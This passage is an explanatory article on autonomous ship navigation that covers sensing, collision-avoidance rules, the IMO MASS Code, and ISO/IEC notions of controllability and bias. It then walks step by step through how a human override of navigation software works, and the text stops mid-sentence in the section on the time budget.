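# Controllability and fairness in AI ship navigation

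## How an autonomous ship navigates and who supervises it

In autonomous ship navigation, software does work that bridge officers have traditionally done: keeping a lookout, judging the risk of collision, choosing a course and steering it. A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) is a ship that can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction. On some ships the software steers while an officer watches, and a few small survey vessels have nobody aboard. Whether such software is safe depends on its average performance, but also on whether the people responsible can correct it or take over in time (controllability) and whether it performs without unjustified differences across vessel types and situations (fairness).

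The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the main international text, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, in May 2026. The code is voluntary for now and covers cargo ships under SOLAS, the principal treaty on safety at sea.

### From sensors to rudder

Suppose a container ship is heading north at 12 knots (nautical miles per hour) with its navigation software in control. Another cargo ship, 3 nautical miles east and 3.5 north of the first, is heading west at the same speed. The software has to detect the other ship, predict its path, determine which ship must keep clear, and turn if that is its own ship.

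Autonomous ships use several sensors to detect what is around them because each sensor has gaps. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual ones. Radar measures the distance and bearing of objects that reflect its radio waves. It works at long range and in the dark, but sea waves and rain clutter the picture, and longer-wavelength sets resolve small craft poorly. The Automatic Identification System (AIS) broadcasts a vessel's identity, position, course and speed by radio. It has a long range and bad weather hardly affects it, but a crew can switch it off, and false signals occur. Cameras show enough detail to distinguish a ferry from a tug, but they lose that detail in haze, rain, snow, glare and darkness. Thermal cameras partly fill that gap. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, resolves differences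 of about two centimetres, but only over short to medium distances, so it is mostly useful for berthing.

The software must then combine these outputs into one list of objects. *NavEYE* (2026) describes one such system, which starts with the vessels detected in the camera image and matches each with radar and AIS data by bearing and distance. If the image shows a ship 40 degrees to starboard (the right-hand side), and a radar echo and an AIS report both fall on that bearing at a similar distance, the software treats all three as one ship. It then has the ship's position, name and picture. If the match is wrong, the display can show one ship as two or two ships as one.

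Next comes the forecast. Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation*, use the two measures that are standard at sea: the time to the closest point of approach (TCPA) and the distance at that point (DCPA). Both assume that neither ship changes course or speed. Let p be the other ship's position relative to one's own, and v one's own velocity minus the other's. Then:

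TCPA = (p · v) / |v|²

DCPA = |p − v × TCPA|

In the example, p is (3, 3.5) and v is (12, 12), so the TCPA is 78/288 of an hour, or about 16 minutes. The DCPA is 0.35 nautical miles, or about 650 metres, which is close for large ships. If the other ship changes course a minute later, the forecast no longer holds and the software has to compute a new one.

Who must act depends on the COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. For two power-driven vessels in sight of each other they distinguish three encounters (a separate rule deals with vessels that are fishing, under sail or otherwise special):

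- **Head-on:** both vessels turn to starboard and pass each other port side to port side, that is, left to left.
- **Crossing:** the vessel that has the other on its own starboard side keeps clear, and avoids passing ahead of the other if it can.
- **Overtaking:** a vessel coming up from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam (the line straight out from its side) keeps clear, on whichever side it passes.

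The give-way vessel must keep clear of the other vessel, called the stand-on vessel, by acting early and substantially. The stand-on vessel must hold its course and speed so that the give-way vessel can plan around it. It may manoeuvre once it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not taking proper action, and it must manoeuvre once the give-way vessel can no longer prevent the collision alone. The first threshold is awkward to program because the regulations do not define "apparent" in minutes or miles. In fog, vessels that cannot see each other follow a different rule, which has no give-way or stand-on roles.

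In the example, the westbound ship is on the container ship's starboard side, so the container ship must give way. Patil and colleagues at Texas A&M University and the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) describe a planner that can turn this duty into a manoeuvre. ABS is a classification society, which inspects ships and certifies their safety. The planner searches over velocities, meaning heading and speed together. For each vessel whose TCPA and DCPA fall below set thresholds, it rules out every velocity that would lead to a collision if both ships then kept their course and speed. These velocities form a cone. Where the COLREGs call for a turn to starboard, the planner allows only velocities beyond the cone's starboard edge. It widens the cone to account for uncertainty about the other ship's position and speed. It also adds forbidden regions for shallow water, which it approximates with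 circles.

From the remaining velocities, an optimiser picks the one closest to the velocity the ship would have kept without traffic. Here that means turning to starboard far enough to pass behind the other ship. If no velocity remains, the planner commands a stop. Patil and colleagues tested this method only in simulation, and the stop command is harder to carry out than to specify because, as they point out, ships have large inertia and respond slowly. Finally, the same kind of feedback control that autopilots have long used converts the chosen course and speed into rudder and engine commands.

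Machine learning sits mostly at the start of this chain. Neural networks, which developers train on large sets of labelled pictures, find and classify vessels in camera images. Decoding AIS, computing the closest approach and holding a course need no learning. Planning is where practice is less settled. Patil and colleagues set out the trade-offs:

- Optimisation over a moving time window handles constraints in an orderly way, but the computation grows with the traffic.
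- Path-search methods need extra modules to comply with the COLREGs.
- Deep reinforcement learning, in which software acquires manoeuvres by trial and error, can produce complex avoidance behaviour, but it needs a lot of training data and people find the result hard to inspect.

Commercial descriptions contain less detail. The Japanese shipping company NYK (2025), announcing a car carrier with an autonomous navigation system, listed image recognition, radar target analysis, display of collision risks, an evasion plan and automatic steering. It used the word "AI" only for the image recognition.

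### Master, crew and remote operator

Under IMO's Code, a human master is responsible for the ship at all times, whatever the software is doing. The master may work from a Remote Operations Centre (ROC), a place away from the ship where people can operate some or all of its functions. But if anyone else is on board, even a single engineer, the master should be on board too. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any moment.

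The onboard crew are the master, officers and other operational staff physically on the ship. A remote operator is a qualified person who operates some or all of the ship's functions from a remote operations centre (ROC). Under the Code, remote operators' qualifications should be no lower than those of seagoing officers. The survey company OMS already employs certified master mariners to pilot its uncrewed vessels, according to MarineLink's *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore* (2026).

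The term "remote operator" covers two different jobs. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) distinguishes remote control, in which the operator steers the ship in real time, from remote supervision, in which the software steers while the operator monitors and intervenes only when needed. It further divides supervisors into backup operators, who follow the incoming information and decide whether to take over, and passive-control operators, who stand by until the system requests help.

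The passive arrangement frees the operator's attention, but it depends on the software detecting its own failure. If the camera and radar both miss a small fishing boat, the software won't send the operator a request.

### Limits of operation and what happens beyond them

No system works in all conditions, so IMO's Code calls for stated limits at two levels. The Operational Design Domain (ODD) is the range of conditions in which a single system is designed to work. A camera-based detector, for example, might have an ODD of daylight with visibility above two nautical miles. The Operational Envelope (OE) describes what the whole ship can and cannot do safely, and covers wind, sea state, area, radio coverage and the division of work between people and machines. One of the Code's model limits is a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles, and the applicant fills in the number.

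A ship can be within its OE even when one of its systems is outside its ODD. For example, if fog reduces visibility to one mile, the detector is outside its ODD, but the ship is still within its OE as long as the OE allows it to continue on radar and AIS at lower speed. Under the Code, this is a degraded state.

A fallback state is more serious: a predefined state that the ship enters when it cannot stay within its OE. Suppose the radio link to the ROC fails on a stretch of coast where the envelope requires one. The ship might then slow down, leave the traffic lane and anchor. The Code provides for this by asking that anchoring gear work remotely or autonomously during fallback, and that the ship be able to notify its crew and remote operators of the change. Contingency plans cover whatever goes wrong beyond that. (One paragraph of the Code, on redundancy, uses "fallback state" for a system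 that carries on at reduced performance. That fits the degraded state better, and the formal definitions are the safer guide.)

All of this depends on the software detecting when it has reached a limit. The Code says that a system should be able to detect whether it is within its ODD. Wind speed is easy to measure, but it is much harder to tell whether the view ahead still resembles the conditions engineers designed a detector for.

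### Ships in service and on trial

Japan has a group of autonomous ships in commercial service under the MEGURI2040 programme, which is largely funded by The Nippon Foundation, a private grant-making body. The 135-metre container ship *Genbu* began regular voyages between Kobe and Tokyo on 30 January 2026. *World's 1st Automated Coastal Container Vessel (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (The Nippon Foundation, 2026) rates *Genbu*'s navigation as equivalent to "Level 4", a term borrowed from the scale for self-driving cars, meaning full automation in a designated area under certain conditions. The programme also includes a passenger ferry, a vehicle-and-cargo carrier and a second container ship. When the last of the four ships passed its government inspection on 25 March, The Nippon Foundation (2026) announced that all of them could now operate autonomously.

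Accounts differ on how much people still do on these ships. The Nippon Foundation's *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* (2026) describes "crewless" operations. In NYK's *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program Solving Social Issues by Developing World-leading Technologies* (2026), however, the consortium's project director, Satoru Kuwahara, says the ships can run without onboard personnel when conditions permit but are not designed for hands-off operation around the clock. He says people step in when traffic is dense or the system becomes unstable. In his words, "the bridge is unmanned, while personnel remain on the vessel".

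In his even more modest staffing example, a coastal cargo ship that now has two people on each of three watches could manage with one per watch, and the system would replace the other.

Kuwahara's account is the better guide because he describes what the engineers built, and it is consistent with the inspection rules. NYK explains that the final inspection permits a ship to sail autonomously with its own crew aboard and without the developers. A ship with this permission does not necessarily use it, however. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) reported that the ferry's operator would make full use of the autonomous functions once the crew knew the system better.

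The Norwegian electric cargo vessel *Marit* is built to cross the Oslofjord without a crew. In July 2026, however, Krogness reported in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* that two people were still aboard pending final approval, able to take control if necessary. The article also describes *Reach Remote 1*, a 24-metre seabed survey vessel that already sails uncrewed and is operated remotely from shore. For cargo ships, the aim is to have one shore crew oversee several vessels. During normal operation, the crew would see only the most critical information on screen. If a ship had a problem, an alert would sound and the displays would switch to the full overview that operators now have for *Reach Remote 1*. If several ships had problems at once, another crew would take over some of them.

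Plans for the open ocean are at an earlier stage. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* reported in June 2026 that the Korean firm Avikus, its parent HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, the shipowner Polaris Shipping and ABS are studying whether a 325,000-tonne ore carrier could sail with its bridge empty on stretches with little traffic. Polaris intends to use the ship's operating data to set the boundary between manned and unmanned stretches, and its chief operating officer says the calculation will take crew response times into account.

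## What controllability and fairness mean for a ship

The crew response times that Polaris plans to count are useful only if the crew can take over from the software once they have responded. Controllability here concerns whether they can, though the word already has other meanings in ship and car engineering. Fairness is a more unusual term for a cargo ship, since most writing on fair software concerns systems used to evaluate people, such as loan applicants.

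### Controllability in the AI standards

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) jointly publish general standards for AI. Their basic vocabulary, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022), treats controllability as one part of trustworthiness. The glossary *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?* reproduces the standard's definition of controllability as the property of an AI system that "allows a human or another external agent to intervene in the system's functioning".

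This definition is easy to meet. The agent need not be a person, so if a second computer could stop the engine whenever the navigation software steered for shallow water, the software would count as controllable even with the whole crew asleep. The definition also sets no time limit, so turning the ship after a collision would still count as an intervention.

ISO/IEC and IMO also use the word "autonomous" differently. ISO/IEC calls a system autonomous if it can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, and automated if it only functions without human intervention under specified conditions. IMO calls a process autonomous if it can determine control actions without human intervention under specified conditions, so IMO's autonomous ships are automated systems in ISO/IEC's terms.

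ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification, adds two conditions. The system must be able to represent its state to whoever controls it, and it must accept and execute instructions that change that state. On a bridge, this could mean a display showing that the software has classified an object as a buoy and will hold its course, and a helm order that moves the rudder. A system that can no longer receive or execute feasible instructions is in what ISO/IEC calls an "out of control state", whether the cause is a broken radio link, a defect, a shortage of resources or a security problem. A ship that its remote operator cannot reach is out of control in this sense even if it holds a perfect course.

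ISO/IEC acknowledges that the display condition has a limit. Nobody can predict every possible output of a deep learning model, so there can always be states that the designers did not identify. On a ship, this affects the camera detector far more than the autopilot.

Much of the specification concerns handing over control. A control point is any part of the system's interface where someone can apply control, such as a switch or a signal receiver. In a transfer, one party releases a set of control points and another takes them over. The transfer itself does not change the ship's movement, since an officer who has taken the helm still has to turn it. Transfers take time, energy and other resources, and the control that follows can have side effects, some irreversible. For example, a hard turn away from a ferry can put the ship in front of a tanker.

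The operator may also not know that the software ordered ten degrees of rudder a moment earlier, and the software may have no signal showing whether the operator has taken over. ISO/IEC advises designers to remove or reduce such uncertainty and to keep the transfer of control within reasonable limits of time and complexity.

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) defines human controllability broadly, to include the operator's situational awareness and authority to make the final decision, as well as audit trails and regulation. ISO/IEC treats controllability as a technical prerequisite for human oversight, which leaves out the operator's state. Neither definition quite suits a ship, because a master who cannot tell what is happening has little real control, and an audit after the voyage comes too late to change the ship's course. A more useful definition, between these two,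 is the ability of the people responsible for a ship to understand, check, correct and take over automated decisions in time.

### What IMO expects of software and crews

IMO's Code comes close to this middle meaning. It does not define controllability, but paragraph 10.7 lists four things that software should let the crew and remote operators do. A made-up case illustrates all four. At night, the software reports a buoy two miles ahead, but the object is a small fishing boat.

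- They should be able to interpret the situation from accurate, timely, sufficient and unambiguous information. The display could show the label "buoy" together with its basis, say a weak radar echo and no AIS signal.
- They should be able to verify at any time whether the output is accurate and the system is performing well. An officer could compare the label with the thermal camera picture.
- They should be able to take over, or to adjust or override what the system does, in a time frame that minimises risk and disruption. Adjusting might mean correcting the label and letting the planner compute a new course. Taking over would mean steering by hand.
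- They should be able to give timely input and direction and get understandable feedback. The officer could order the system to stay a mile clear of the fishing fleet and see a confirmation.

Paragraph 8.7 addresses the same subject from the perspective of the people involved, who should have ample time and sufficient information to establish situational awareness and assume responsibility. Under a much stronger provision in the same paragraph, the responsible crew and remote operators should "always be able and prepared" to take over autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task".

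Any handover in traffic carries some risk, and the aim in paragraph 10.7 is only to minimise it. The Code also provides for times when an operator ashore cannot take over at all, such as when a security incident has cut communication and the ship is in a fallback state.

A more workable reading, based on the context of dividing functions between people and software, is that designers should not give the software a task that the people on watch could not resume. Even this is demanding, because it is hard to call an operator "prepared" who stands by until the system requests help. Paragraph 8.7 contains no measure of preparedness for deciding whether such an operator qualifies.

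### Manoeuvrability and the car industry's rating

Naval architects also use "controllability" to mean how readily a ship turns, stops and holds its course. This depends on the hull, rudder and engine, and it is the same whether a person or a computer gives the orders. It doesn't determine whether a person can override the ship's software. A loaded ore carrier that needs miles to stop can still have software that hands over control at the press of a button. However, the longer a ship needs to turn, the earlier a person has to take over.

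Engineers who apply ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, rate each hazardous event by its severity, by how often people are exposed to the situation, and by its controllability. The controllability classes run from C0 to C3, with C3 for the events that people are least able to control. FAME's *Controllability* (2025), an entry in a taxonomy of automated road transport, gives the definition from the standard's 2018 edition as the ability to avoid harm through the timely reactions of the people involved, who can include passengers and people near the vehicle, possibly with outside support. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) quotes a narrower version that mentions only the driver.

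The rating applies to an event, not to the software. With the same software and crew, a steering failure at 12 knots would be easy to control in open water and very hard to control in a narrow channel. Shinde and colleagues want to adapt the rating to driverless vehicles by replacing the driver's reaction with the system's own fallback capability and adding predictability, meaning how well people outside the vehicle can anticipate what it will do.

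Predictability has a counterpart at sea, where the give-way vessel plans around a stand-on vessel that has to hold its course. But a ship could do well on both and still leave its master unable to intervene, so even the revised rating is no substitute for controllability in the IMO's sense.

### Bias against boats

ISO/IEC TR 24027, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups in comparison to others". By this definition, software can be biased against a boat. Treatment includes perception and prediction as well as decisions, and a group is a subset of objects with shared characteristics, such as wooden fishing boats under ten metres. A detector that regularly finds these boats later than steel boats of the same size is biased, whether or not anyone intended it.

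Fairness is harder to apply to ships than controllability. ISO/IEC uses "bias" for the inputs and building blocks of a system and "fairness" for its outcome, especially its possible impact on society. Fair treatment respects established facts, beliefs and norms, and is not determined by favouritism or unjust discrimination. The people in a boat can suffer an injustice, though the boat itself cannot, and they are the reason to care which boats the software misses.

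A ship's software is unfair only when it treats things differently without justification. Much bias is useful, and ISO/IEC points out that AI systems need systematic differences in treatment to work at all. A detector has to treat a hull differently from a wave, and a planner has to treat a vessel that is fishing differently from a container ship because the COLREGs set different rules for them.

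IMO's Code addresses bias in one sentence, paragraph 10.8: "Software should be designed and developed to prevent unintended bias." Bias is not among the Code's 44 defined terms. For undefined terms, the Code refers to SOLAS, a 1974 treaty that is unlikely to define it. Paragraph 10.8 does not specify which groups to compare or how to measure bias. A footnote to the chapter lists software standards, but not ISO/IEC's report on bias or its specification on controllability.

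The sentence could therefore refer to different faults. Unequal performance across groups is the most natural reading, but statisticians use "bias" for any constant error, such as a camera system that places every ship 5 per cent too far away. The word could also refer to automation bias, people's tendency to favour a computer's suggestion over correct information from elsewhere.

The word "unintended" is also a problem. Suppose a developer learns in testing that the detector misses kayaks, and sells it anyway. A lawyer could argue that the difference is no longer unintended, because the developer knew of it and accepted it. A better test is whether the difference is justified, because knowing about it does not justify it.

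A stronger basis for fairness is one of the Code's general objectives, that all ships should be able to coexist safely without negatively affecting each other. Software that endangers one class of vessel more than others is hard to reconcile with this objective, although it is doubtful whether "all ships" includes kayaks.

### Why both belong to reliability

Controllability and fairness appeared together in ship research before IMO adopted its Code. In *Considerable Risk Sources and Evaluation Factors for Artificial Intelligence*, Lee and Lee (2023) listed what can make AI risky on ships and the factors for evaluating it. The risk sources, which they derived from ISO/IEC's vocabulary, include the level of automation, lack of transparency, the complexity of the environment, hardware problems and the maturity of the technology.

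Lee and Lee's evaluation factors are robustness, reliability, resilience, controllability, explainability, predictability, transparency, fairness, jurisdictional issues, and four standard scores for classifiers (precision, recall, accuracy and F1). All but the four scores match headings in ISO/IEC's vocabulary, in the same order. This suggests that Lee and Lee included fairness because it was in that vocabulary, not because they had found a ship that overlooked fishing boats. They present the list as a proposal and expect users to adjust it to the application.

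Still, the classifier scores show why fairness should be considered alongside them. Recall is the share of vessels present that a detector finds. Suppose a test contains 950 cargo ships and 50 fishing boats, and the detector finds 945 of the cargo ships but only 15 of the fishing boats. Its overall recall is 96 per cent, but its recall for fishing boats is 30 per cent.

Lee and Lee list reliability separately, as does IMO's Code, where it has a narrow meaning. Systems should perform their required functions effectively over the period the manufacturer specifies, up to the planned maintenance, and software should be tested throughout its life to check that it remains effective. A system can meet this standard without being fair or controllable. Examples are a detector that consistently misses 35 out of every 50 fishing boats, if the specification contains only an overall figure, and an override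 button that never fails but is two decks away from the officer.

People who ask whether a ship's navigation is reliable usually want to know whether they can count on it to keep clear of whatever is out there and whether someone will be able to step in if it doesn't. Reliability in this broad sense includes both fairness and controllability. ISO/IEC expects controllability to improve a system's reliability and functional safety, especially where the technique behind the system is not fully explainable or its behaviour cannot be verified.

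### Is fairness at sea only robustness?

A sceptic could accept all this and still think the word "fairness" unnecessary. arc42, a website on software quality, quotes another ISO/IEC standard's definition of robustness as the degree to which an AI system can maintain its functional correctness "under any circumstances". According to ISO/IEC (2023), robustness is part of reliability in that standard. The type of vessel ahead is surely a circumstance, so a detector that works on steel ships and fails on wooden boats is not robust, and engineers can repair it without discussing fairness.

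A detector that performs equally well on every vessel type in all conditions is both robust and fair. The work needed to get there, such as collecting more pictures of wooden boats and testing the detector on them in fog, is also much the same under either name. But robustness to weather and fairness between vessels do not always occur together, as two imaginary detectors show. The figures are the shares of vessels that each detector misses.

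| | Cargo ships, clear | Cargo ships, fog | Fishing boats, clear | Fishing boats, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 1% | 1% | 20% | 20% |
| Detector B | 5% | 30% | 5% | 30% |

Detector A would pass a test of robustness to weather because fog does not affect it, but it is 20 times as likely to miss a fishing boat as a cargo ship. Detector B performs equally on both kinds of vessel but is far too weak in fog. Relying on fairness alone is therefore risky, because a system can treat all vessels equally and still be dangerous to all of them.

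Detector A's fault can be described as a lack of robustness to vessel type, without mentioning fairness, but engineers will find it only if they think to test vessel type. When they test robustness, they start from a list of conditions, most obviously weather, light and sea state. To test fairness, they have to start from the people the ship could hit and compare how often the system misses each group.

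The difference matters once a system has failed a test. IMO expects software to be robust within its domain of use, so a developer can address poor robustness by narrowing the domain. This is reasonable for fog, because when visibility drops the ship can slow down, wait for the fog to lift, or have an officer take over. But a developer could also declare that the detector is meant only for vessels longer than 12 metres. The detector would then count as robust, but the ship would still meet smaller fishing boats because it cannot choose which vessels it encounters.

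Weather and vessel type can also be correlated. If a fishing fleet works off a foggy coast, errors that look like a weather problem mostly affect the fishermen.

The objection therefore holds for robustness tests that report every vessel type separately and set a required level for each. An administration that required such tests would not need the word "fairness". The Code's paragraphs on robustness, however, refer only to adverse conditions and a variety of circumstances, so a developer can satisfy them without reporting results for fishing boats separately.

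### Responsibility without the means to discharge it

A ship's master may be responsible whatever the software does, yet unable to control it. Leite Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, calls this a "capability gap", in which a person holds operational responsibility but lacks the information, time, authority or means to intervene that they need to fulfil it. He distinguishes this from the more familiar concern about a general "responsibility gap" for autonomous ships. The Code names a responsible person, though it does not settle who is legally liable after an accident.

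In his reading, closing the gap takes more than a good display. The master needs enough information to judge whether an output is reliable in the present conditions, though not an account of every computational step. The master also needs time to act on that information, and the Code's rule on navigation calls for an override that is simple, independent of the controlled system and immediately available. Lines of authority must be clear, which is harder when one remote operations centre serves several ships. Investigators must also be able to reconstruct afterwards whether intervention was realistically possible, and the Code calls for ships to keep their data for at least 30 days for this purpose.

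Leite Neves da Luz gives the example of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which obliges states to require the masters of their ships to help people in danger at sea. A master ashore can formally hold that duty, but cannot perform it if the uncrewed ship has no rescue equipment that works without a crew.

This is a lawyer's interpretation of the Code, and he does not claim to have found the gap on any particular ship. He wants IMO to look for it during its planned trial period by studying near misses and attempted overrides under time pressure, instead of just counting voyages without casualties. That seems right, because a ship can complete hundreds of voyages in light traffic without anyone learning whether its master could have stepped in.

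Unequal detection can leave a ship's master enough time to intervene for some vessels but not for others, even though the master is equally responsible for avoiding them. At 12 knots, a ship covers a nautical mile in five minutes. Suppose it has to begin its turn at least 0.4 miles from a drifting vessel to miss it. If the software reports a drifting cargo ship at 3 miles, the master has 13 minutes to notice, check and intervene. If it reports a drifting fishing boat only at 0.5 miles, the master has 30 seconds.

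## How a human override works, step by step

A fishing boat detected late leaves the master 30 seconds. In that time, someone has to notice the danger, understand it, choose a manoeuvre and order it. The software then has to release control, and the ship has to turn. IMO defines an override as taking over control of functions or systems that are under autonomous or remote operation, which is only one of these steps. Even if the override works perfectly, the ship can still hit the boat if an earlier step takes too long.

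In this section's example, a 200-metre cargo ship is sailing at 15 knots (7.7 metres per second), and its software is steering. An operator in a remote operations centre (ROC) supervises the ship, and the master is aboard but not on the bridge. A small motorboat with a dead engine is drifting in the ship's path.

### Detecting the boat and alerting someone

The detection step turns radar echoes, camera images and AIS reports into a list of objects with positions, courses and speeds. A small motorboat often has no AIS transmitter, so the software depends on radar and cameras to detect it. If the software detects the boat clearly, it can usually plan a way around it without help. It needs the operator if it cannot find a safe manoeuvre, or if it detects something ahead but cannot classify it.

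If the software fails to detect the boat, or picks up its echo but dismisses it as a wave, the operator gets no alert. Both errors are especially likely with small boats. The operator may still spot the boat, but only if they happen to look at the camera picture.

When the software detects a danger, it has to alert someone. Under IMO's Code, each situation should trigger no more than one alert where practicable, and the alert should give the operator enough information to understand the consequences and choose an action. An alarm about a dangerous vessel should appear at the station that handles collision avoidance, and the operator has to acknowledge it there. The master should receive alerts at all times.

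An alert can fail even when it sounds, because it may be one of twenty, the operator may silence it and then turn to something else, or it may go to the wrong station. Under the Code, only the station of the operator in charge should present an alert for handling, although other stations may display it. This stops a bystander from silencing an alarm, but it depends on the system correctly recording who is in charge.

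The problem grows with the number of ships an operator oversees. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, expects one operator to oversee several ships on long ocean transits. For a station that handles several ships, the IMO wants alerts sorted by ship and a way to delegate one ship's alerts to another station. Delegation relieves a busy operator, but the colleague who receives the alert starts without knowing the situation.

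### Understanding the situation and deciding

The operator now has an alert, a chart display, a radar picture and some video, and must use them to work out what the object is, how long the ship has, what other traffic is nearby and what the software is about to do. Fjørtoft and Rødseth (2020), in *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*, require the interface to give the operator enough time to understand the situation and act correctly.

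What the software is about to do can be the hardest part to read. Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, illustrate the difficulty with an ordinary autopilot:

- With no obstacles ahead for long enough, the operator can leave the autopilot to steer.
- In waters with obstacles, the operator has to keep assessing whether it is still safe to leave it on.
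- In the same waters, but with an anti-collision radar that gives an alert early enough, the operator can leave it alone until the alert sounds.

The autopilot does the same thing in all three cases, and a display that shows only "autopilot on" would look the same, but the operator's duty is different. If the operator expects the software to avoid the boat while it is waiting for a command, the ship sails straight on.

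Wennersberg (2025), in *Autonomi på kurs*, describes two working modes that are easy to confuse. Under "operator control", the operator is in charge, perhaps with some help from the automation, and must be able to intervene immediately. Under "operator assisted", the automation can control the ship but needs the operator's continuous attention. Wennersberg discusses these modes alongside the Code's requirement for a task allocation summary, which records which tasks fall to people and which to machines in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. An operator with two minutes left to act needs to see on the screen who is in control, and the Code accordingly expects remote operators to know this and which systems they can control.

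Once the operator understands the situation, they issue a command. ISO's *Ships and marine technology* (ISO/TS 23860, 2022), a vocabulary for autonomous ships, distinguishes several ways of intervening. In tactical control, the operator changes a condition, such as the minimum distance to other vessels, and the software works out the manoeuvre. In direct control, the operator sets a specific value, such as the next waypoint.

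Tactical control is quick and lets the computer calculate the maneuver, but it works only if the boat is on the software's list of objects. If the software has discarded the boat's echo as a wave, a minimum distance of one mile will not apply to that boat. The operator then has to steer the ship directly and check that the turn will not create a new danger. Under IMO's Code, action to avoid one collision should not lead to another situation with an intolerable risk.

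### The command crosses the data link

An officer on the bridge can steer through the ship's own wiring, but a remote operator's command has to travel by radio, as does the video the operator relies on. Because of the delay, the operator sees where the ship was a moment ago, and the ship receives the command a moment after the operator sends it.

In *Advancing Remote Control Capabilities for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Bokern, Piotrowski and Steidel (2025) measured such delays for the German Aerospace Center. They fitted a test vessel with four cameras and connected it to an ROC over two mobile networks in Emden harbour. A command took about 280 milliseconds on average over the 5G network and 625 milliseconds over the older LTE network. Sending the commands through an encrypted tunnel made almost no difference. Video delays averaged between 63 and 131 milliseconds, depending on the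 camera and the network.

Bokern and colleagues compare the delays they measured with the limits set by the classification society Bureau Veritas, which are 1,000 milliseconds for control and 2,500 for video. On average, both the 5G and LTE networks stayed within these limits. At 15 knots, the 200-metre ship covers about 2 metres in the time a command takes over 5G and about 5 metres over LTE. If both delays reached their limits, the ship would cover 27 metres. That could matter alongside a quay, but it is small compared with the distance the ship covers while a person reads a display.

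Interruptions are a bigger danger. In trials by Bokern and colleagues, 15 to 24 per cent of video packets were lost over LTE, compared with 3 to 5 per cent over 5G. When they ran two operator stations over LTE at once, the connection dropped completely. The signal also weakened near harbour structures such as cranes and dry docks. They ran only five trials with one vessel in one harbour, so the exact figures will not apply elsewhere, and a ship far offshore would use satellites instead.

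### The software gives up control

When the command arrives, the software has to stop steering and let the command through to the rudder. The main rule, paragraph 16.5 of IMO's Code, calls for a simple, independent and immediate override from every location where someone can control navigation.

Independence is the hardest of these conditions to meet. If the override is a button in the navigation program's own menu, it stops working when the program freezes. A separate switch that disconnects the program from the steering gear would still work. Independence is harder to arrange for a remote operator, because the command has to pass through a receiver and a computer on board. Engineers can at least keep that path separate from the software that plans the course.

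Software can also give up only part of its control. Suppose the operator takes the rudder and slows the engine, but a separate program for keeping to the schedule raises the speed again. Under the Code, the navigation system should coordinate with other systems to prevent such conflicting commands.

Software that takes control back is a more awkward case. Suppose the operator turns the ship to starboard, sees the boat move clear of the bow and lets go of the controls. If the software still has no record of the boat and resumes its planned route, it will turn the ship to port, towards the boat. Paragraph 16.5 covers gaining control but sets no condition for giving it back. Under the nearest rules elsewhere, the document describing a ship's operations should include criteria for each change of mode, and once an emergency alarm is active, designated people should be able to control the ship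 until the emergency is over. A sensible design would require the operator to hand control back deliberately.

### Two people at the controls

Suppose the master has also heard the alert and reached the bridge. The master orders a turn to port while the remote operator orders one to starboard. Either order could save the boat, but if the steering system accepts both, one after the other, the ship may continue almost straight ahead.

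Paragraph 18.2.5 of the Code is meant to prevent this. People should not be able to control the ship from several locations at once, and displays at the ROC and on the ship should clearly show which location has control. The ship should never be without control during a transfer, and the stations should be able to exchange and synchronise all the information they need. Transfer should still be possible during a failure or emergency at the ROC.

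The last condition makes the first harder to meet. The simplest way to guarantee a single point of control is a lock that only its holder can release. But if the ROC holds the lock and then loses power, nobody there can release it. The master must therefore be able to take control without the ROC's consent, and the ROC's controls must then stop working even if its operators don't yet know about the change. Paragraphs 16.5 and 18.2.5 give priority to neither the bridge nor the ROC. Designers have to decide beforehand which has priority, because two people trying to avoid a collision won't have time to discuss it.

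A planned transfer is much easier. When command moves to an ROC or between ROCs, the new master should have enough time to learn the situation before taking responsibility. An override to avoid a drifting boat has to work without that preparation.

### The ship turns

In the last step, the ship should change course in response to a rudder order. How much sea it needs to do so depends on its hull, rudder and speed. IMO's *Standards for ship manoeuvrability*, which governments have encouraged for ships built since 2004, set limits for ships of 100 metres or more. The key measure here is the advance, which is the distance the middle of the ship travels in its original direction from the rudder order until the heading has changed by 90 degrees. With the rudder hard over, at 35 degrees or the maximum permissible angle, the advance should be at most 4.5 ship lengths, or 900 metres for the 200-metre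 ship.

A cautious order can waste much of this distance. With only 10 degrees of rudder, a ship meets the standard if it travels no more than 2.5 lengths before its heading has changed by 10 degrees. That is 500 metres, or 65 seconds, and the change would be hard to notice from the drifting boat.

Stopping takes even more room. With the engine full astern, the ship should stop within 15 lengths, measured along its path, and an administration may allow very large ships up to 20. For this ship, 15 lengths is 3,000 metres, or 1.6 nautical miles. If the software detects the boat one mile ahead, only a turn can be relied on to avoid it.

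### The time budget

The time budget is the time between detecting a danger and the last moment at which a manoeuvre can still avoid it. The manoeuvre must have taken effect by then, so its own duration also comes out of the budget. An override can succeed only if

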